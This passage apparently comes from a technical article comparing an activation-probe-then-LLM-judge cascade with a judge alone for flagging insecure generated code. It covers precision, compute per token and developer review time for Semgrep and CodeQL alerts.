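| Programs the judge reads | 1,000 | 429 |
| Cost of the judge | $7.30 | $3.13 |
| Insecure programs flagged | 13 | 11 |
| Secure programs flagged | 113 | 45 |
| Precision | 10% | 20% |

The cascade would halve the cost and double the precision, but a second stage can't catch a flaw that the probe has dismissed. If the probe's AUROC were 0.648 instead, it would send only 37 of the 60 insecure programs to the judge, which would flag eight. These figures combine results from unrelated datasets, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how a real cascade would perform.

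The large reduction in first-stage compute also depends on which model's activations the probe reads. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. On a 500-token program, that is 70 trillion operations for a 70B judge, while their attention probe needs about 8 million. This comparison leaves out the compute needed to produce the activations, which is right for a probe on the generator. A probe on a separate 7B reviewer first needs the reviewer's forward pass, which takes about 7 trillion operations, a tenth of the judge's total instead of a ten-millionth. Getting a yes/no probability from the same reviewer takes about as many operations, so the probe is worth training only if it is more accurate. Compared with a judge that reasons at length before its verdict, a probe uses far less compute because it generates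 no text.

For most teams, though, the time spent on false alarms will cost more than the computing. Suppose a developer takes ten minutes to check each flagged program. If 6% of programs are insecure, checking Semgrep's alerts on 1,000 programs would take about 55 hours and find 32 insecure programs. Checking CodeQL's alerts would take 20 hours and find 20 insecure programs. Checking only the programs that both tools flag would take about 12 hours and find 18.
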